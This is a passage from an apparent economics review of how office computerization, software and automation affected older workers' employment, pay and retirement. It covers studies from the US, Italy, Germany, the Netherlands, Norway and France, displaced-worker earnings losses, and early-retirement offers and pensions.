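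| Group | Extra exits to non-participation a year, per 100 workers | Extra moves from full-time to part-time a year, per 100 workers | Annual pay of full-year workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All aged 50–69 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −2.5% |
| Men | 0.7 | 0.4 | None clear |
| Women | 1.8 | 0.9 | −6% |
| High school only | 1.3 | 0.8 | −3% |
| Some college | 1.9 | 1.2 | −6% |
| College degree | 1.1 | 0.4 | None clear |
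| Office and administrative jobs | 2.4 | 1.5 | −6% |
| Managers | 1.7 | 0.7 | −2% |
| Aged 60–64 | 1.7 | 0.4 | None clear |
| Aged 65–69 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −4% |
| Self-employed | None clear | None clear | +5% |

Among people who worked all year, women bore almost all of the loss of pay. Hudomiet and Willis suggest that women were harder hit because they were less likely than men to learn to use computers. But the table compares men and women with gaps of equal size, so this explanation works only if the measure understates women's gap. A simpler explanation is that many of these women had office jobs, where the effects were largest. Hudomiet and Willis suggest that the effects were larger there because computers eliminated some of the jobs and because clerks had less freedom than professionals to keep working without a computer.

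Willis (2013), in *The Cognitive Demands of Work and the Length of Working Life*, had already found that people in computer-intensive occupations retired earlier, and that the effect was nearly twice as large for women as for men. He followed Americans born between 1931 and 1941 who had full-time jobs in 1992, and checked every two years until 2010 whether they had retired. The effect was about the same for women at every age from 54 to 70. For men it was just as strong until 61, then disappeared at 62, the earliest age for claiming Social Security.

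Willis's explanation for the women fits the payback formula. Many were in clerical jobs where typing was giving way to spreadsheets, databases and presentations. Learning these programs probably did little for an older secretary's pay, because pay scales were rigid and younger, more computer-literate women were competing for the same jobs. He thinks the men may have been split between those whose work computers took over, who had left by 62, and those who became more productive with computers and stayed. He didn't test this, and he called his findings tentative.

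Willis compared occupations, while Friedberg, who found that computer users retired later, tried to isolate the effect of using a computer on the individual. Both results can be right if computer-heavy occupations pushed out the people who hadn't kept up and kept those who had. Willis's measure was fixed for each occupation, so he couldn't separate the effect of computers from that of anything else computer-heavy occupations had in common. The later study avoids this problem by following changes in the gap within the same occupation.

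Social Security probably also contributes to the large effect at ages 60 to 64. In Willis's sample, the share still working fell from about 65 percent at age 61 to 40 percent at 63. Someone who is tired of the new computer system at 57 may have nothing to live on if she leaves, but at 62 she can claim Social Security. Hudomiet and Willis add that people still working at 65 to 69 are a selected group, which may be why fewer of them left.

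### How well the estimates hold up

Hudomiet and Willis could link only 69 percent of eligible workers to a record one year later, about 7.3 million out of 10.6 million. The survey follows addresses, so anyone who moved dropped out. People who lose their jobs move more often than others, so the linked data probably understate job loss. Hudomiet and Willis expect the problem to be small at ages 50 to 69 and see no reason for it to have varied with computerization. But some workers, such as typists, may have lost their jobs because of computerization and then moved. If many did, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

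The timing of the gap is a bigger worry. Hudomiet and Willis couldn't estimate a separate path of computer use for each of the 191 occupations, because the calculation usually failed. Instead they used a score for how much each occupation involves computers, taken from O*NET, a US government-sponsored database of occupations. Occupations with similar scores therefore get similar estimated paths. The data are mostly from the mid-2000s, so the scores describe jobs after most of the change had happened. Any other upheaval in computer-heavy occupations around 1990 would coincide fairly closely with the gap.

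Early-retirement offers are the obvious alternative explanation. If large firms were installing computers and also paying older office staff to leave, the estimated effect of the gap would include departures that the payments caused. The gap had no clear effect on whether self-employed people stopped working, but that fits either explanation, because no employer can require them to use a computer or pay them to leave. The payments may also have been how firms dealt with the gap, in which case both explanations could be true.

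The results held up under several changes to the method. When Hudomiet and Willis replaced the 24,448 groups with just 16, defined by education and age, a gap of 0.1 added 0.9 exits per 100 workers in the over-time comparison and 1.5 in the age comparison, compared with 1.0 and 1.2 using the original groups. The estimate therefore appears not to depend on how finely they divided occupations. But this also means that much of it comes from broad differences between education and age groups, where changes in pensions could distort it most. Allowing for the shrinking of some occupations made almost no difference.

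Hudomiet and Willis counted moves into occupations that paid at least 10 percent less on average. Their comparison over time shows no effect, and their comparison by age shows that older workers with a wider skills gap were less likely to make such a move. The same goes for moves into less computerized occupations. These results are surprising because a secretary who couldn't manage the new software would be expected to take a worse-paid job, and Autor and Dorn found older workers drifting into such jobs in places where routine work had been common. NBER's summary lists "transfers to less intensive jobs" among the harms to older workers, which the estimates support only if it means part-time work.

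Hudomiet and Willis think that people who had fallen behind may have stopped looking for any other job, including a worse one. That fits the rise in non-participation, and the calculation misses anyone who left work because it covers only people who had jobs at both interviews. The occupation data are also poor. Until 1994 the survey coded a person's occupation afresh each time, so a small change in how she described her work could look like a new job. About 16 percent of workers appear to move to a lower-paid occupation every year, which is implausibly many. This evidence is too weak to show that older workers avoided worse jobs.

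### How the averages could look even

The temporary computer skills gap is compatible with Belbase and Chen's finding that older workers' job shares moved almost in step with everyone else's. These shares count only people with jobs, so they wouldn't change if extra older workers left routine and nonroutine jobs at the same rate. Belbase and Chen's main comparison also runs from 1979, before most offices had computers, to 2017, after the gap had closed, so a setback that peaked around 1990 and then faded would barely show up in it.

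One extra departure per hundred workers each year is easy to miss in national figures, but leaving at 60 instead of 63 can be a serious loss for the worker. Most older workers in these occupations learned to use a computer or never needed to. Even with a gap of 0.1, that was true of nine in ten.

### Evidence from Italy, Germany and the Nordic countries

Hudomiet and Willis know only the average gap in each group, so they can't tell whether the people who left were the ones who couldn't use the computer. Studies of individuals can show this, though it is harder to show cause and effect with them. *Employment transitions and computer use of older workers* (Biagi, Cavapozzi and Miniaci, 2013) uses unusually good data from the Bank of Italy's household survey, which asked people both how well they could use a computer and whether they used one at work. The paper follows 512 male employees aged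 47 to 60 from 2000 to 2002, and 362 of them to 2004.

More than half of the men couldn't use a computer at all. The percentages who had left work were:

| In 2000 | Left by 2002 | Left by 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Couldn't use a computer | 26 | 37 |
| Could, but didn't at work | 17 | 34 |
| Used one at work | 9 | 19 |

Men who used a computer at work were about 12 percentage points less likely to have left, over both two and four years, after controlling for age, education, health, years of pension contributions and type of job. Biagi and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of knowing how to use a computer from that of using one at work, and found no clear effect of either by itself. They conclude that training helps older workers stay only if the job lets them use what they learned. The percentages are in line with that conclusion, but only about 50 men knew how to use a computer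 and didn't use one at work, which is too few to be sure.

To allow for men who had learned to use a computer because they planned to keep working, Biagi and colleagues used family characteristics as instruments, such as how many relatives at home could use a computer and how many children lived there. The estimated effect was still 12 points, but its margin of error more than doubled and it was no longer statistically significant. They prefer the simpler estimate because a test showed no sign that the men's plans had distorted it, but with such a wide margin of error, the test would have missed a fairly large distortion. The number of children at home is also a questionable instrument, since a man who is still supporting children has a good reason to keep working whether or not they taught him to use a PC.

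Schleife (2006), in *Computer Use and Employment Status of Older Workers*, the published version of her German study, found a difference of about the same size over two years. Over four years the German difference shrank to 7 points, while the Italian one persisted. This may be partly because Schleife counted a move to part-time work as a change of status and Biagi and colleagues did not. German men also had many ways to retire early. In West Germany the share of men aged 60 to 64 in the labor force fell from 70 percent in 1970 to 33 percent in 2000, so most men would have left the labor force by their early sixties whether or not they used a computer.

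The American estimates imply a larger effect on individuals. A gap of 0.1 means that about ten workers in 100 lack a skill they need. If the extra 1.0 to 1.4 people who leave each year all come from those ten, each of them is 10 to 14 points more likely to leave in any year, or roughly 18 to 24 points over two years. The Italian and German figures are about 12 points. The surveys differ in too many ways to expect a close match, but the American estimates may also include departures by people who could use the computer, whether because employers gave up on older staff as a group or because something else was pushing them out.

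The Italian data closely match the American data on what happened to men who left work. Of the men who had left work by 2002, 69 percent were drawing a pension from their job and 28 percent were unemployed. Only 8 percent of those who had left were back at work in 2004.

*Extended Working Lives in Denmark and Finland* (Komp-Leukkunen, 2024) examines retirement once nearly everyone used a computer, using interviews from 2017 with about 2,400 people aged 51 to 70 who were working or retired. Among those who had ever used a computer at work, computer training made no clear difference to whether they were still working. Years of experience with computers made no clear difference in Denmark either, but in Finland each extra year went with slightly higher odds of being retired. People who had never used a computer at work had odds of being retired about seven times as high in Denmark and three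 times as high in Finland. Komp-Leukkunen attributes this gap to office work being easier on the body. She didn't hold education or occupation constant, so low schooling or hard manual jobs may explain why people who had never used a computer retired early, and a computer might have made no difference to them.

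## What happened to older employees inside firms that bought new technology

Hudomiet and Willis could estimate how many secretaries used a computer in a given year, but not whether a particular secretary's employer had just bought new software. In several countries, tax and social security offices record each person's pay and employer year by year, and statisticians can join those records to surveys of what firms bought or how they reorganized. Researchers can then follow the same people before and after a change at their own firm and, in some countries, after they leave it.

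Firms choose when to invest, so changes in pay or staffing after a purchase may have other causes. A firm may buy software in a good year, when it is also raising everyone's pay, or automate in a bad year, when it is already cutting staff. Much of the work in these studies goes into separating the effects of the purchase from whatever else was happening at the firm.

### Pay at firms that bought software

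*Twisting the demand curve* (Barth, Davis and colleagues, 2023) used US Census Bureau data to link firms' software to their workers' earnings. The data cover more than a decade, according to a 2021 Keystone article about the research, also titled *Twisting the Demand Curve*. Software rose from 5 percent of US business investment in 1980 to 33 percent in 2019, according to the Rotman School of Management, where one of the researchers works.

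Barth and colleagues started with a standard method that splits pay into a part each person carries from job to job and a part everyone at the firm shares. They refined it by comparing each person only with herself during one unbroken stretch with one employer, so it doesn't matter whether firms with a lot of software hired better-paid people to begin with. They also let each firm's shared part change over time, which removes the effect of good years in which a firm both bought software and paid everyone more.

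Barth, Davis and colleagues (2020) report in a working paper that employees earned more when their firm had more software, but that this gain shrank after age 50 and was about zero after 65. The gain from investment in equipment other than information technology instead grew after 50.

The equipment result helps to rule out another explanation. A 62-year-old who threatens to quit has fewer places to go than a 40-year-old, so an employer might give her a smaller share of the gains from any investment. The shrinking gain would then have nothing to do with software. To see why the equipment matters, write the rise in pay as

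pay gain = s × p

where p is the extra output that the investment allows a person to produce and s is the share of it that she can get from her employer. Both may vary with age. Suppose software and a new machine would each add $100 a week to anyone's output, and that a 40-year-old can claim half of it but a 62-year-old only a quarter. The older worker would gain $25 from either purchase, half of what her younger colleague gets. If weak bargaining were the whole story, both gains would shrink with age, but only the software gain did. Even if s does fall with age, it cancels out when one gain is divided by the other, and the software gain still falls relative to the equipment gain. So software must add less to older workers' output, compared with other equipment, than it adds to younger workers'.

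This reasoning assumes that s is the same for both kinds of investment, and it may not be. A machinist who is the only person able to set up a new machine can use that to bargain for higher pay. Software may instead contain the knowledge that made an older clerk hard to replace, which would weaken her bargaining position. Technology and bargaining would then be two parts of one explanation. The equipment comparison shows that older workers don't bargain poorly in general, but software could still weaken their position.

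On this evidence, a firm's purchase of software had about no effect on a 66-year-old's pay, while her colleagues' pay rose. Hudomiet and Willis found that pay fell, but partly because people worked less. The software study also compares people only while they stay with the firm, so it leaves out the later pay of anyone who quits when the new system arrives. If the people who coped worst left soonest, the gain for those who stayed overstates what software did for older staff as a whole.

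Barth and colleagues also found that software raised the earnings of high-wage workers relative to low-wage workers, and earnings at high-wage firms relative to low-wage firms. An older clerk on low pay at a low-paying firm therefore probably gained little, even without any loss due to her age.

### Who moved up and who left in Germany

In *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers* (2023), Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg took West German firms with at least ten workers from an annual survey and matched them to the social security records of everyone the firms had ever employed. The records cover 1975 to 2010 and show where people went after leaving.

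Battisti and colleagues measure technology by counting organizational changes. Every three years from 1995 to 2010, firms reported in the survey whether they had passed decisions down to lower levels, introduced teamwork, set up profit centers (units that keep their own accounts), or merged or restructured departments. A firm's score for each three-year period is the number of these changes it reported, from 0 to 4. Battisti and colleagues argue that the changes tend to accompany new technology. A profit center needs a new computer system, for example, and firms that invested more in information technology scored higher, although a firm can also merge departments without buying computers.

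Firms that made these changes cut the share of their staff in routine jobs, but on average their routine workers were as likely as similar workers elsewhere to have a job three years later, and their earnings were no lower. They were also more likely to move into an abstract job, Battisti and colleagues' term for analytic and managerial work. For example, a warehouse worker might become a technician or a data-processing specialist. Usually 2.9 percent of routine workers would make such a move within three years, and each change raised that share by 0.15 percentage points. Three quarters of the additional moves were inside the same firm.

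Results change sharply at age 55, which the average doesn't show. The table groups routine workers by their age at the start of each three-year period. "None clear" again marks estimates too close to zero to count as an effect.

| Age at start | Still working 3 years later | Effect of each change on the chance of working | Effect of each change on the chance of an abstract job |
|---|---|---|---|
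| Under 30 | 86% | None clear | +0.15 points |
| 30–49 | 92% | None clear | +0.16 points |
| 50–54 | 74% | None clear | +0.14 points |
| 55–59 | 42% | −1.3 points | None clear |
| 60–62 | 20% | −0.5 points | None clear |

People in their early fifties moved up about as often as younger ones in absolute terms, and from a much lower starting point. From age 55, the moves up disappeared and people left work instead. If the effects add up, a firm that made all four changes would have lowered the share of its 55-to-59-year-olds still working by about 5 percentage points. Battisti and colleagues found that most of those who left did not return to work over the next decade.

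Among all workers aged 55 to 62, each technological change lowered the chance of having a job three years later by 1.25 percentage points. The figure was almost the same for workers in routine jobs, workers in abstract jobs and workers with a university degree, so routine work does not explain the effect. Average earnings fell by 1.3 percent of previous pay, counting people without a job as earning nothing. Nearly all of that loss therefore came from people who stopped working, with little sign of pay cuts for those who stayed.

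Battisti and colleagues attribute the break to the short payback period. The table supports this with a figure they don't stress. Only 42 percent of routine workers aged 55 to 59 were still working three years later, even though many of their firms had changed nothing. With so many leaving anyway, neither the worker nor the firm could count on even three more years. Battisti and colleagues add that older workers might find the new skills harder to learn, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

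To check whether the departures followed the changes or came before them, they compared 520 firms that made no changes in one three-year period and at least two in the next with 2,626 firms that made none in either. Older workers' chances of staying in work had moved in parallel at the two groups of firms before that, and the largest difference appeared during the period of change. In a separate test, older workers also did worse than younger colleagues in the same firm. That makes it unlikely that the changing firms were simply worse places to work, although a pension offer aimed only at older staff during a reorganization would produce the same pattern.

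### Which German firms retrained their staff

Firms that reorganized also trained more people. Over a typical three-year period, about 18 percent of employees received further training, and each change added 1.3 percentage points. The increase was 3.0 points for university graduates and 2.5 for people with an apprenticeship, but only 0.8 for those with neither.

Firms moved more routine workers into abstract jobs if they already trained many apprentices or recognized a union. Apprentices in Germany's national scheme are young people who learn an occupation by working in it. Firms that trained many of them already had instructors and courses, so retraining a 45-year-old cost less. German unions advise firms on training and run courses themselves, often at heavily subsidized rates.

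Neither finding proves that other firms would get the same result by copying these ones, because firms that invest in apprentices may be more likely to keep their staff anyway. Almost all the workers who moved up were under 55, so the findings give little reassurance to those who are older. Even for younger workers, the immediate pay gain was modest. Pay grew by 4.5 percent for those who moved up within their firm and by 2.5 percent for those who stayed in routine work, although abstract jobs paid about a third more on average.

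### Automation and computers in the Netherlands

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) examined Dutch firms' spending on automation and on computers separately, whereas the German index combines them. It found that spending on automation cost existing employees 9 percent of a year's earnings over five years, and that older workers lost more. Spending on computers caused no such loss.

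The working paper, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), describes the design in full and estimates a loss of 10 percent instead of 9. It covers 35,567 private firms outside finance from 2000 to 2016. It measures automation as the amount in a firm's accounts paid to outside suppliers of automation services, which include self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. These services made up only 0.44 percent of the average firm's costs, but the spending came in bursts. Bessen and colleagues count an automation event when automation's share of costs is at least three times the firm's usual level. About 29 percent of the firms had at least one such event.

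Bessen and colleagues compared workers at firms that automated in a given year with workers at firms that automated at least five years later. Firms that never had a burst would have been a misleading comparison, because employment at the automating firms was growing about 2 percent a year faster. The two groups were matched on sector and pay in the previous three years, and included only people who had been with the firm for at least three years. The timing of a burst was close to random. A model that predicted the year from firms' characteristics was only 4 to 5 percent more accurate than guessing.

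The losses built up slowly, possibly because Dutch employers can't easily dismiss permanent staff. They grew from about 1 percent of earlier annual earnings in the year of the burst to 3 percent in the fifth year. In the fifth year, 12.5 percent of workers at automating firms left, compared with 8.8 percent in the other group. The cumulative loss was about 4,000 euros a person, of which extra benefits replaced about 600 euros.

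Bessen and colleagues attribute the loss to time out of work, since they found no strong evidence of lower daily pay. But time out of work explains only part of the loss. The average worker spent 13 extra days without a job over the five years, less than 4 percent of one year, while the loss was 10 percent. Falls in daily pay too small for the study to detect could account for some of the rest.

People aged 50 and over lost an average of 3.1 percent of their earlier earnings in each of the five years, or about 15 percent of a year's pay in total. People in their forties lost about 7 percent in total. The estimate for the older group is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 4 to 27 percent, and the gap between the two groups is only just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between the older group and workers under 40 are even less clear.

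Older workers didn't leave automating firms at higher rates than younger ones, but they spent longer without work afterward, either because they had trouble finding another job or because they decided not to look. By the fifth year, automation had raised the share of all workers in early retirement by 0.3 percentage points, from 1.7 percent, and the oldest workers accounted for the whole increase.

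Bessen and colleagues studied computers using a separate investment survey and the same rule for identifying a burst of spending. In a typical burst, a firm spent about 2,500 euros per worker on computers, compared with about 400 in other years. Existing employees lost no earnings, were no more likely to leave and spent no more time out of work. This held when Bessen and colleagues excluded firms that had automated around the same time.

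The comparison doesn't show that office computers were harmless. The survey defines computers as hardware and leaves out software. By the 2000s, when these bursts of spending took place, most Dutch offices already had computers, and a firm that spent 2,500 euros per worker may have been replacing old machines with faster ones. Employees who had learned a word processor ten years earlier had little new to learn. The result also averages over all ages, so it could hide a loss confined to people over 55.

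Much of what the study calls automation happened in offices. Firms in information and communication spent the most on it per worker, ahead of professional services, retail and manufacturing. Office software that answers routine customer inquiries takes over work that employees had been doing, whereas a new PC leaves the work with the employee. The Dutch contrast is therefore better read as one between taking over a process and replacing a tool than as one between robots and computers.

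Some workers may also have gained from computers and others lost, even where there was no loss overall. Roesch (2024), in *Automation Worker Dynamics in MNEs and domestic firms*, used Dutch data on firms and their employees and found that bursts of spending on information and communication technology raised wage growth at multinationals and lowered it at domestic firms. Opposite effects like these could roughly cancel out in an average.

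### Changes that workers could see coming

Using figures for whole industries, Bartel and Sicherman found that steady technical change delays retirement while sudden change hastens it. Hægeland, Rønningen and Salvanes (2007) tested the same idea in *Adapt or withdraw?* with data on individual Norwegian firms.

The study covered workers aged 50 to 66 in manufacturing companies, using firm surveys from 1997, 1999 and 2001 and almost 141,000 observations of individuals. It measured expected change by the rate at which the firm normally bought machinery and equipment, a category that includes furniture and vehicles. It measured sudden change by whether the firm reported introducing new or significantly improved production processes in the past three years. It then estimated the chance that someone had retired, taking account of wealth, education, sick leave, local unemployment, pension entitlement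 and whether the firm was downsizing.

Men aged 62 to 66 retired later at firms that regularly bought a lot of equipment. Their chance of retiring was 1 to 2 percentage points lower where the usual investment rate was 10 percentage points higher. There was no clear effect for women. After a firm introduced a new process, the chance of retiring was about 5 percentage points higher for men aged 64 and 66, and about 4 percentage points higher for women aged 65.

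The evidence on sudden change is patchy. Hægeland and colleagues estimated fourteen effects, one for men and one for women at each age from 60 to 66. Three are clearly positive and one, for men aged 60, is clearly negative. Chance alone would produce about one clear result among fourteen, so the pattern is probably real, but the results for particular ages are unreliable. Hægeland and colleagues also acknowledge that workers may have expected a new process before it arrived. The result for steady change is hard to interpret because workers who dislike constant retraining may have left firms that change steadily long before they turned 62.

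### Fewer older people hired

An age group can shrink at a firm even if the firm pushes none of its members out. Aubert, Caroli and Roger (2006), in *New technologies, organisation and age*, studied this in France by measuring each age group's share of the wage bill, the total a firm pays its staff. A group's share falls if the firm employs fewer of its members or pays them less relative to other staff.

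The working paper *New technologies and new forms of work organization* (2005) links a late-1990s survey of computerization and reorganization to payroll records and company accounts. It treats a firm's equipment as fixed in the short run, so the firm can change only how many people of each age it employs. Older workers had a smaller share of the wage bill at innovative firms, and younger workers had a larger one. This was true for both men and women and within occupations, so it doesn't simply reflect innovative firms needing fewer clerks and more engineers.

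New technology reduced the hiring of older workers. After a firm reorganized, both older and younger workers became less likely to leave, but the drop was much smaller for older workers.

The hiring result fits the payback formula, because an employer who must train a recruit on the system would rather train one who will stay for twenty years. It may also help explain why older Dutch workers spent longer without a job. If modernizing firms are the most reluctant to hire a 57-year-old, an older worker who loses a job to one firm's new system may be turned down by other firms that are installing their own.

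A later paper, *New Technologies, Workplace Organisation and the Age Structure of the Workforce*, used a different French survey and found the same bias against older workers in services as in manufacturing. Fewer older people joined innovative workplaces, and more of them left. Both French studies compare one firm with another, and young firms with young staff may be quicker to adopt new technology. That would produce some of the same pattern even if the technology displaced no one.

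### Why the results differ

| Study | Country and years | What counts as technology | Result for older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barth and colleagues | United States, more than a decade | Software | Pay gain shrinks after 50, about zero after 65 |
| Battisti and colleagues | West Germany, 1992–2010 | Number of organizational changes, from 0 to 4 | At 55–62, each change lowers the chance of working three years later by 1.25 points |
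| Bessen and colleagues | Netherlands, 2000–2016 | Bursts of spending on automation services; separately, computer hardware | At 50 and over, automation costs about 15 percent of a year's pay over five years |
| Hægeland and colleagues | Norway, manufacturing, 1997–2001 | Usual equipment purchases; new production processes | Men of 62–66 retire later with steady investment; some people in their mid-sixties retire earlier after a new process |
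| Aubert and colleagues | France, late 1990s | New technology and new ways of organizing work | Smaller share of the wage bill, fewer hired |

The studies disagree partly because they define technology differently. Battisti and colleagues count a departmental merger as technological change. Bessen and colleagues treat restructuring as a possible source of error, and their estimate barely changed when they removed firms that had merged, split or restructured. The loss became somewhat smaller when they removed firms that had recently gained a new top earner, a sign of new management. A new boss may buy an automated system and push out older staff as part of the same plan, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm the system caused. Battisti and colleagues can't answer that from their German study, although they found a similar shift toward younger staff when they used investment in information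 technology in place of their index.

The results also depend on whether a study follows people who leave the firm. Suppose a firm with ten 60-year-old employees installs new software, two of them leave work because of it, and the other eight get a 2 percent raise. A study that tracks pay only while people remain at the firm would report a 2 percent gain, while a study that follows all ten and counts the two who left as earning nothing would report a loss of about 18 percent. Barth and colleagues' method resembles the first study's and Battisti and colleagues' method resembles the second's, so a gain in America and a loss in Germany don't contradict each other. The Dutch study follows people who leave, but its main results cover only those with at least three years at the firm. More recent hires lost nothing from automation, perhaps because they had less to unlearn or because the firm had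 hired them with the new system in mind.

National rules affect what a struggling worker does next. In Norway, people at firms covered by a negotiated early-retirement scheme could draw a pension from 62, and waiting did not increase it, so even a small disruption at 64 could lead someone to stop working. The unemployment benefits that Spitz studied gave Germans in their late fifties a similar way to stop working. Dutch workers could claim unemployment benefits for up to 38 months, so a 60-year-old who had given up on work might appear in the records as unemployed until 63. Hudomiet and Willis found that Americans who fell behind mostly left the labor force without becoming unemployed. Part of that difference may reflect which payment was available rather than whether people wanted another job.

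The four European studies also start in the 1990s or later, when many offices had already had computers for a decade. They show how older employees fared when a firm replaced or extended its systems, but not how longtime typists fared when they got their first PC. In the United States, the gap in computer use between older and younger professionals was widest before these studies begin, so the people with the most to learn may have left their jobs before anyone could track them.

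## After the job ended: lower-paid work, early-retirement offers and pensions

Suppose an insurance company moves its claims onto a new computer system and closes the department where a 57-year-old clerk has worked for twenty years. Economists would call her a displaced worker, meaning she lost her job because her employer closed, cut staff or abolished the position. She can take another job, probably at lower pay, or keep searching, perhaps for years. She can also stop working if she can find an income that lasts until her pension starts. Her age and her country's benefit rules strongly affect which of these happens.

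Most research on displaced workers combines office clerks with factory and shop workers, so it is a better guide to how much losing a job hurt workers than to how often computers caused the loss.

### Pay in the next job

The usual benchmark is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), which used the quarterly earnings of 5 percent of Pennsylvania's employees from 1974 to 1986, matched to information about their employers. The study followed 9,568 people who had been with one firm since at least 1974 and left it between 1980 and 1986, and compared them with 14,028 who stayed. To separate layoffs from ordinary resignations, it concentrated on firms whose workforce had fallen more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak.

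Six years after leaving such a firm, people were earning less than they would have by staying. The gap was about 25 percent of their old pay and had hardly narrowed since the third year. Their earnings had begun to slip three years before the job ended, so a comparison with the final year's pay would have missed almost half of the loss. People who found work in the same industry were still 18 to 20 percent down, and factory workers who left manufacturing were 38 percent down.

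Five years after losing their jobs, workers from finance and services, the closest group to office workers in these figures, were losing $2,530 a year in earnings, compared with $11,200 for workers from primary metals (in 1987 dollars). The typical person in the sample had earned about $23,000, so an office clerk may have lost much less than 25 percent.

The sample was also young, with a median age of 37 among those who left and nobody over 56. It excluded people who retired, because everyone had to have some earnings in every calendar year. The abstract of the published article, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), reports that losses depended only slightly on age, but that finding can apply only to people who went back to work. In *Age Differences in Job Loss, Job Search, and Reemployment*, Johnson and Mommaerts (2010) found that older displaced workers stayed unemployed longer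 than younger ones and took bigger pay cuts when they found work. Older workers were less likely to lose a job in the first place, but only because they had usually been with their employer longer.

### Getting back to work at 55 and at 62

Chan and Stevens (2001), in *Job Loss and Employment Behavior of Older Workers*, estimated that people who lost a job at 55 were 20 percentage points less likely to be working four years later than similar people who had kept theirs. Their earlier working paper, *Job Loss and Retirement Behavior of Older Men*, explains how they made this kind of estimate. They built monthly work histories for 4,973 men aged 50 and over in the Health and Retirement Study, 900 of whom had lost a job through a layoff or closure between 1984 and 1996. They then estimated the chance of returning to work in any month, and the chance of leaving work again.

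A man who lost his job at 55 had a 74 percent chance of returning to work within two years. At 60 the chance was about two in three, and at 62 it was less than one in three. Many of the new jobs didn't last. Of men who started again at 55, 42 percent had stopped working within three years, compared with 21 percent of men of that age who had never lost a job, and much of the difference came from men losing their new jobs too. As a result, only 61 percent of men who lost a job at 55 were working two years later, against 91 percent of the comparison group.

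Men who lost jobs when a whole business closed did about as badly as men laid off individually, which makes it less likely that employers had simply picked out their weakest staff. The sudden drop at 62, when Americans can first claim Social Security, suggests that many men who could draw a pension stopped looking for work. Younger men often kept calling themselves unemployed for years.

Displaced workers could in principle recover lost retirement wealth by working longer. Chan and Stevens found signs of this among men who had been back at work for six years or more, who were less likely to leave work than men who had never lost a job. But *Effects of Late-Life Job Loss on Wealth and Labor Supply* (2013), which compared retirement wealth using the same survey, found little evidence that displaced workers could make up the difference by retiring later. Part of the reason was the difficulty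 of finding another job.

### When the same job asks for new skills

Our clerk might have done her old job well on her old system, but when she applies for claims jobs elsewhere, every advertisement requires software she has never used. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) estimates that technological change of this kind accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss.

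*Technological change and the consequences of job loss* measures how much computer and software requirements in online job advertisements rose in each occupation between 2007 and 2017, and compares that with displaced workers' earnings before and after they lost their jobs. Workers who lost jobs in the occupations where these requirements rose most lost the most pay. The researchers' summary, which has the same title, attributes this to people who switched occupations. Workers without the new skills moved to lower-paid jobs where their old skills were still useful.

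The 45 percent is an average for displaced workers of all ages, from a period when offices already had computers. It could be higher for a 57-year-old, who has fewer years to earn back the cost of retraining, but that is a guess based on the payback formula. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) offer a competing explanation. They studied people who lost jobs in the Great Recession and concluded that more than half of the fall in wages came from losing a good match between worker and employer. The two shares add up to about 100 percent, but they aren't parts of the same total, because one refers to earnings and the other to wages. They also overlap, since a clerk who is expert in her employer's old claims system, for example, loses both a good match and the use of an outdated skill when she loses her job.

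### What a 57-year-old stands to lose

The table assumes the clerk earned $40,000 a year and ignores raises, inflation and interest. Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad* reports that earnings losses across studies range from 30 to 60 percent in the first year and from 13 to 32 percent after five years or more. The table uses 45 percent for the first year, the middle of the first-year range, and the Pennsylvania figure of 25 percent for every later year. The last row assumes she has a three-in-four chance of returning to work, which is what Chan and Stevens found for men in their fifties.

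| | Planned to stop at 62 | Planned to stop at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the job had lasted | $200,000 | $320,000 |
| Loss if she finds lower-paid work in the first year | $58,000 | $88,000 |
| Loss if she never works again | $200,000 | $320,000 |
| Average loss, with a 75 percent chance of returning | $93,500 | $146,000 |

On average she loses a little under half of the pay she had left to earn. More than half of that average loss comes from the one-in-four chance that she never works again. Wage insurance, a public top-up for people who take lower-paid jobs, would not cover that part.

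The second row is better documented, but the published ranges still allow anything from about $48,000 to $114,000 for someone planning to work until 65. The last row is rougher. It leaves out the time many people take to find work and the high chance of losing the next job, which would make the loss larger, and the chance that she would have stopped before 65 anyway, which would make it smaller. The table excludes benefits, pension rights and health insurance.

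### Paying people to go

A large American company in the 1980s or 1990s might have paid the clerk to leave instead of laying her off. Congress abolished mandatory retirement for most workers in 1986, so companies could no longer make most employees retire at a set age. A company that wanted fewer older workers could instead make an early-retirement offer, which was a payment or pension supplement available for a limited time to staff above a certain age and length of service.

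Early-retirement offers commonly included extra credit in the company pension. A traditional pension pays a percentage of final salary for each year of service and reduces the total for each year that someone leaves early. In a "five plus five" offer, the firm calculated the pension as if the employee were five years older and had worked there five years longer.

Suppose the plan pays 1.5 percent of final salary per year of service and cuts the pension by 4 percent for each year a worker retires before 62. A 55-year-old on $30,000 with 25 years' service would ordinarily get $8,100 a year if she left. With five plus five, the plan treats her as a 60-year-old with 30 years' service and pays $12,420 a year, the pension she would have earned by staying until 60 on the same salary. If she accepts, she gives up $150,000 in pay over those five years and draws $62,100 in pension.

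If her job is safe, she would accept only if she wanted to stop work quite badly. If she thinks the firm will abolish the job next year, refusing would leave her with a pension of about $8,900 a year and a search for work at 56. The offer is voluntary, but she has little choice in the second case. Congress recognized this pressure in the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990, which gave employees at least 45 days to consider a group offer that required them to sign away age-discrimination claims.

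An early-retirement offer also made training less worthwhile. A clerk who can collect an extra $4,320 a year for life by leaving now has less reason to take a course that helps her only if she stays. If the offer comes in the same year as new software, fewer people will learn the software.

Firms couldn't easily aim early-retirement offers at workers who had fallen behind, because everyone who met the age and service conditions could accept. Some who left were excellent with spreadsheets and had been hoping to retire.

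### Public bridges to a pension

European employers had less need to design an offer of their own, because public or industry-wide schemes already paid people to stop.

In Germany, people born up to 1951 could claim a pension at 60 after a spell of unemployment if they had 15 years of contributions, according to *Early Retirement, Capital Adjustment, and Technology Adoption* (Klemm, 2025). Together with the 32 months of unemployment benefits that Spitz studied, this meant that a clerk who lost her job at 57 years and four months could live on benefits until her pension began at 60. Her employer could let her go knowing that she would have an income, most of which other people would pay for.

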